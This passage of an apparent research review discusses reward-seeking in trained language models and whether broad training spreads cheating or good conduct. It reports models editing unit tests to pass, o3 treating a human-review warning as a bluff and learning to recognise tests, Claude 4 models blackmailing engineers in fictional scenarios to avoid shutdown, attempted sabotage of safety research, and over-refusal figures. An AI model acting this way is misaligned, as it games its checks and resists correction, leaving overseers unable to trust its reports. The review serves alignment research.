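Nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please, so the researchers also tested the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. For example, the copy trained to please the grader had a grader gap of 81 points against users when choosing between comprehensions and loops.

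The copy trained to please users gave a less clear result. On the three other sets of tasks, it still leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original gpt-oss-120b did. The original's lean helps explain this, and the researchers also found that this copy had learned its assigned aim least well.

Redwood Research provided a more independent test. It had used reinforcement learning to train two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi.

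The instilled documents never mentioned editing tests. These models also adopted the code style they believed the grader liked. A narrow habit of editing tests would not explain that, so it is good evidence that the training had taught them something broader.

### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. Højmark and colleagues add that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment. Suppressing the model's internal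 representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

Grader awareness is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than a change in behaviour when a model's beliefs about the grader change. A model can detect that its work will be graded even if the grade has little influence on its behaviour. But grader awareness also increased during training at a second company, which used different methods.

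### Longer training and broader training

The o3 results fit the prediction that broad training encourages reward-seeking, but they don't test it. The late checkpoint had trained for longer than the early one, and may also have been trained on harder tasks, more tasks with faulty graders and more kinds of task. Any of these differences could have increased the gap between the two checkpoints.

Difficulty could matter because honest effort eventually stops producing much improvement. In *Countdown-Code*, the experiment in which cheating spread to a standard set of programming problems, some models began to cheat at about the point where their true performance levelled off, and others at about the point where it started to fall. A late o3 checkpoint might similarly have had less to gain from honest work than an early one.

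Redwood's results from two models suggest that faulty grading can increase reward-seeking without much variety. The models' extra training covered one broad kind of task with one kind of grader, yet the gap in gpt-oss-120b rose by 53 points. Variety in OpenAI's own training could still have contributed, because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before the extra training. Kimi started with almost no gap, and its gap grew much less. *Physics of RL* makes a similar prediction, that reward-seeking spreads more easily if it is common at the start. But two models are too few to establish the pattern, and Kimi may just have been less responsive to the preferences of OpenAI's grader and leadership.

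Højmark and colleagues conclude that a wider range of training situations may not remove reward-seeking once a model has it. The same limit applies to minimax regret.

The contrastive method could supply the measure of reward-seeking needed for the experiment proposed in *Physics of RL*. Researchers would have to keep task difficulty and grader quality similar across the copies they compare. They would also need tests outside programming, since a model may seek reward only in settings that resemble its training, and they would need to improve the documents, because a small gap can mean either that a model isn't reward-seeking or that the finetuning failed to make it act on the beliefs.

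### Cheating that spreads between flawed tasks

Training with many graders is more likely to produce a general habit if what a model learns from one faulty grader carries over to others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested for this carryover with a model trained to exploit flawed rewards by gaming code tests, padding answers, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

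Training only on code raised the rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training on all three areas had larger effects than training on any one. This last comparison comes closer to testing variety than the o3 study does. However, if the model trained on all three areas had more training in total, that could explain part of the difference.

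The same experiments give some reason to doubt that a single motive caused all the cheating. Detectors trained on sycophancy could also recognize padding, and those trained on padding could recognize sycophancy, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 between code gaming and the other two. Cheating still spread between code and conversation, although the model seems to have represented the two quite differently.

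Cheating can also spread to harder problems. The models in *Countdown-Code* cheated on LeetCode, a harder set of programming problems, though less often than on the easier set, possibly because hard problems offer fewer chances to cheat successfully.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines how training on one prompt affects cheating on another. The effect occurs only through parameters that the model uses for both prompts, and this sharing can suppress or amplify cheating. Adding tasks could therefore do either, as in the toy model of reward-seeking.

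### Reward as an end or as a means

A large grader gap does not show whether a model values reward for its own sake or is a schemer. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* studies the same o3 run with a simpler test. The prompt contains a direct instruction and a hint that a different answer, an odd number, would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It did not do so when the prompt labelled the number as a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just responding to an obvious hint. By the end of the run, it would decode a hint written in a programming language known for being unreadable.

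The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt described doing so as misaligned. It also sometimes followed the hint when another version of the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user, and it often concluded that the warning was a bluff.

Some people who saw this behaviour found it less worrying because the model seemed to want only the reward in the current episode. One of the experimenters replied that nobody could tell what kind of reward-seeker it was. A reader objected that a schemer would be foolish to take such obvious bait, since this would reveal its misalignment. The experimenter answered that a schemer might correctly expect developers not to do expensive retraining over a toy test, and that it might also have found reward-seeking so effective in training that it no longer needed to think about its long-term goal.

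The objection is a good argument against a careful schemer, but it is less informative about o3, whose reasoning in these tests was so convoluted that it is hard to attribute any careful strategy to it. The experimenter also doubted that this model was pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. He or she expected the problem to become more serious as developers train models for such tasks.

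The released version of o3, which had been through safety training, followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. The experimenter thinks this was partly because the released model had learned to recognize alignment tests, so the lower rate doesn't show how much of the reward-seeking had disappeared and how much the model had learned to hide.

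## Whether broad training can spread good conduct instead

Training on many tasks favours whatever earns reward in all of them. That may be cheating if the graders have similar flaws, or honesty and care if the graders consistently reward them. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by adding a little training in good conduct to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run.

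### Training for beneficial traits

The researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote conversations that each tested one trait in one of twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 busy warehouse robots before a tour in 50 minutes, which requires new firmware. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet, specifies when to abort and states the remaining risk. Each conversation had its own grading criteria.

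These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the other 95%. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same compute, but trained only on the standard mixture. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the comparison model scored 0.406.

The improvement also spread to tests that other people had built for other purposes. On 53 tests of deception, cheating, health advice and similar matters, the trait-trained model gained an average of 9.1 percentage points and did better on 44. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model was significantly worse on 3.

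Overlap in subject matter does not explain this. When the researchers used only health conversations for the 5%, the model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. One of these tests uses coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, and the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, still improved on health tests.

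The gains depended on rewarding good conduct, and varied situations alone were not enough. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2% of the time. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. When the researchers compared the models only on questions that both had answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

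That average includes the seven trait tests, which closely resemble the training. The average gain on the other 13 tests was about 0.06, and the two models scored almost the same on a test of scheming (0.551 and 0.549). But refusing is sometimes the right response to a test that invites misconduct, so leaving out refusals may understate the improvement.

Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test whether more varied conversations would work better. The health-only model had a larger average gain than the model trained in all twelve domains, but the two averages cover different sets of tests. The health-only result suggests that good conduct can spread from a single subject, at least when the other 95% of the training is broad. A direct test would be to train copies of the model on one, three and twelve domains, with the same number of conversations each time.

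### Safety training that covered only chats

Anthropic has better evidence on variety, though it first studied how bad conduct spreads. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave models information about ways to cheat, then trained them on coding tasks where those cheats earned reward. At about the time the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other settings, including by trying to sabotage safety research. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

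MacDiarmid's team found three effective remedies: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more diverse, and telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. Narrower safety training had left a large gap. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misconduct to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misconduct remained in tests where the model worked as an agent.

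Anthropic later found a similar gap in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the main cause was safety training made up almost entirely of chats without tools. The absence of tools was a constant feature of that training, like the coin's position in CoinRun.

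Researchers tested the effect of variety by training an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 on different mixtures of tasks. The basic tasks contained a harmful request and little else. The varied tasks kept the same request but added more complex background instructions and descriptions of tools. The model never needed the tools, and a human user was always present. Including the varied tasks nevertheless made the model improve faster on tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The effect was small but statistically significant.

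This was level diversity, since refusing the harmful request was still right. The diversity helped even though the new tasks did not closely resemble the tests, which suggests that developers don't have to anticipate every situation in detail. But this was one comparison on one model, and the researchers judged success only by conduct.

Large numbers of similar examples helped less. In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the transcripts included better ethical reasoning. A dataset about one twenty-eighth the size, in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, worked as well as the improved transcripts, and the model trained on it did better in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5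 had trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Training a model on examples of good conduct does not always improve its behavior in other settings. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing to behave well, and another on documents about AI systems behaving badly. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but the copies showed no consistent difference in realistic chats or agent tasks.

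Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AI systems. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In another, the benefits of the documents about principles lasted through reinforcement learning. Both the documents and the later training were different, and Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour. Good conduct may last better when later training keeps rewarding it.

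### Bad conduct that returns in familiar contexts

Dubiński and colleagues found that adding good examples can hide bad conduct instead of removing it. They finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question was about a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

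In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure computer code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt also asked for the answer in a coding format, the rate was 22.3%. The questions had nothing to do with computer security, so the bad conduct still extended beyond insecure code, but it appeared mostly when the prompt resembled the training data.

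The good examples in these mixtures never showed good behavior in the context where the model had learned to behave badly. Every fish recipe was unsafe, so the model could learn one habit for fish and another for everything else. The harmless recipes were not distinguishing examples, in the terms used for proxy goals, and adding more cake and salad recipes would be like adding more CoinRun levels with the coin at the wall.

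Training on good data after the bad data worked better than mixing the two, though not perfectly. After GPT-4o was finetuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, its rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on standard questions and 0.41% with the coding format.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested Anthropic's third remedy, inoculation prompting. MacDiarmid's team had reported that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90%. The reward for cheating stays the same, so what spreads seems to depend partly on how the model interprets its behavior. In Dubiński's experiments, though, the instruction could later trigger misconduct, and sometimes an instruction with the opposite meaning could too. These experiments used imitation, and the problem was usually smaller when the model trained on its own answers, which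 is closer to reinforcement learning.

### Two attempts to reproduce the wider misconduct

At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tested how readily bad conduct spreads in other models by trying to reproduce Anthropic's result (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families on difficult programming problems with three available cheats, such as making the program exit before the tests could run. Some models' prompts described the cheats but asked the models not to cheat. Other models learned about the cheats from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents.

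Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. Among the Olmo models that had learned from documents, average misalignment scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65%. On standard questions about unrelated matters, the rate never exceeded 3.5%. The GPT-OSS models did not learn to cheat from the documents alone. Telling models that cheating was allowed did not clearly help.

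Golechha and colleagues suggest that three cheats were too easy to memorize. With more kinds of cheats, a model might have to learn a general tendency to seek reward, which could lead to wider misconduct.

The experiment with deliberately varied cheats gives some reason to doubt this. Its two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, discovered the cheats during reinforcement learning. Their scores for wider misconduct stayed close to zero on six tests from the Anthropic study, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Partway through training, the researchers told the models that cheating was evil. The models soon went back to cheating but still did not misbehave more widely.

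Finetuning these models on examples of bad behaviour did produce emergent misalignment, so they were not immune to it. Varied cheats may have taught them a set of separate techniques, while a few simple cheats might teach a model to think of itself as a cheater. But the experimenters acknowledge that their training may have been too weak, and without a comparison group they could not tell whether the variety of cheats made the difference.

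The published results may overstate how easily misconduct spreads. One reader of that experiment's write-up said several researchers had tried and failed to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating, and never published. Good conduct may also spread more easily in some models than in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues say their result needs testing in other settings.

### Whether the models care about good conduct or about the grader

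A competent reward-seeker is honest wherever it expects honesty to earn reward, so OpenAI's trait-trained model would look the same on most of the 53 tests whether it valued honesty or its grader's approval. A fitness-seeker that wants developers to keep using it, or a model with many separate good habits, could also do well on them.

The experiment with varied cheats shows that this is a practical concern. After training, both models sought reward more often, but their scores for wider misconduct stayed near zero. A developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the change.

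Other results show how much a model's conduct can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a cheating Olmo model it was in an evaluation reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically did, although they stress that the samples were small. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that training o3 to reason about written rules against scheming cut its covert misconduct from 13% to 0.4%, but warns that the model's greater awareness of being tested may account for some of the drop.

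Of the reinforcement learning studies discussed here, only the one by Jagadeesh and colleagues offers much evidence against the reward-seeking explanation. Its trait-trained model did better on 14 of the 16 tests that used data from real conversations with users, so it had not simply learned to recognize artificial tests. But the average gain on these tests was only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all the tests. A reward-seeker might also assume that real conversations are graded, or behave well in them out of habit.

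The coding problems that can be passed only by cheating are more informative. A model that treated the tests as its grader should have cheated to pass them, but the health-only model cheated less than the comparison model. This is evidence against the model being a crude reward-seeker, but not against it being one that expects someone to check for cheating and penalize it. The evidence is also mixed. On a related set of impossible coding tasks, the model trained in all twelve domains misbehaved 47.3% of the time, almost as often as the comparison model (49.7%).

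The researchers also checked whether the trait-trained model had learned to hide bad intentions. A second AI system read the model's reasoning and detected misconduct at least as well as it did in the comparison model. This is some evidence against concealment, but written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether a model is seeking reward.

The trait-trained model was also harder to corrupt. A prompt that encouraged bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. The trait-trained model may have cared more about patients, or been more confident that its real grader favored safe advice. It also kept more of its good conduct after finetuning on harmful medical advice. But the comparison model in that test had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues could not tell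 whether the benefit came from the traits or from reinforcement learning in general.

Anthropic's experiments do not settle the question of motive either. Kutasov and colleagues used their advice dataset to train by imitation, with no reward, so learning what a grader rewards is a less natural explanation for the benefits. But their comparison of varied and simple tasks did use reward, and they did not test whether the model's conduct depended on its beliefs about the grader.

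Researchers could test this by measuring the grader gap for honesty in a trait-trained model, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. Comparing the gap in models trained in one domain with the gap in models trained in twelve would show whether varied training makes good conduct less dependent on the grader, or only teaches the model that more graders reward it.
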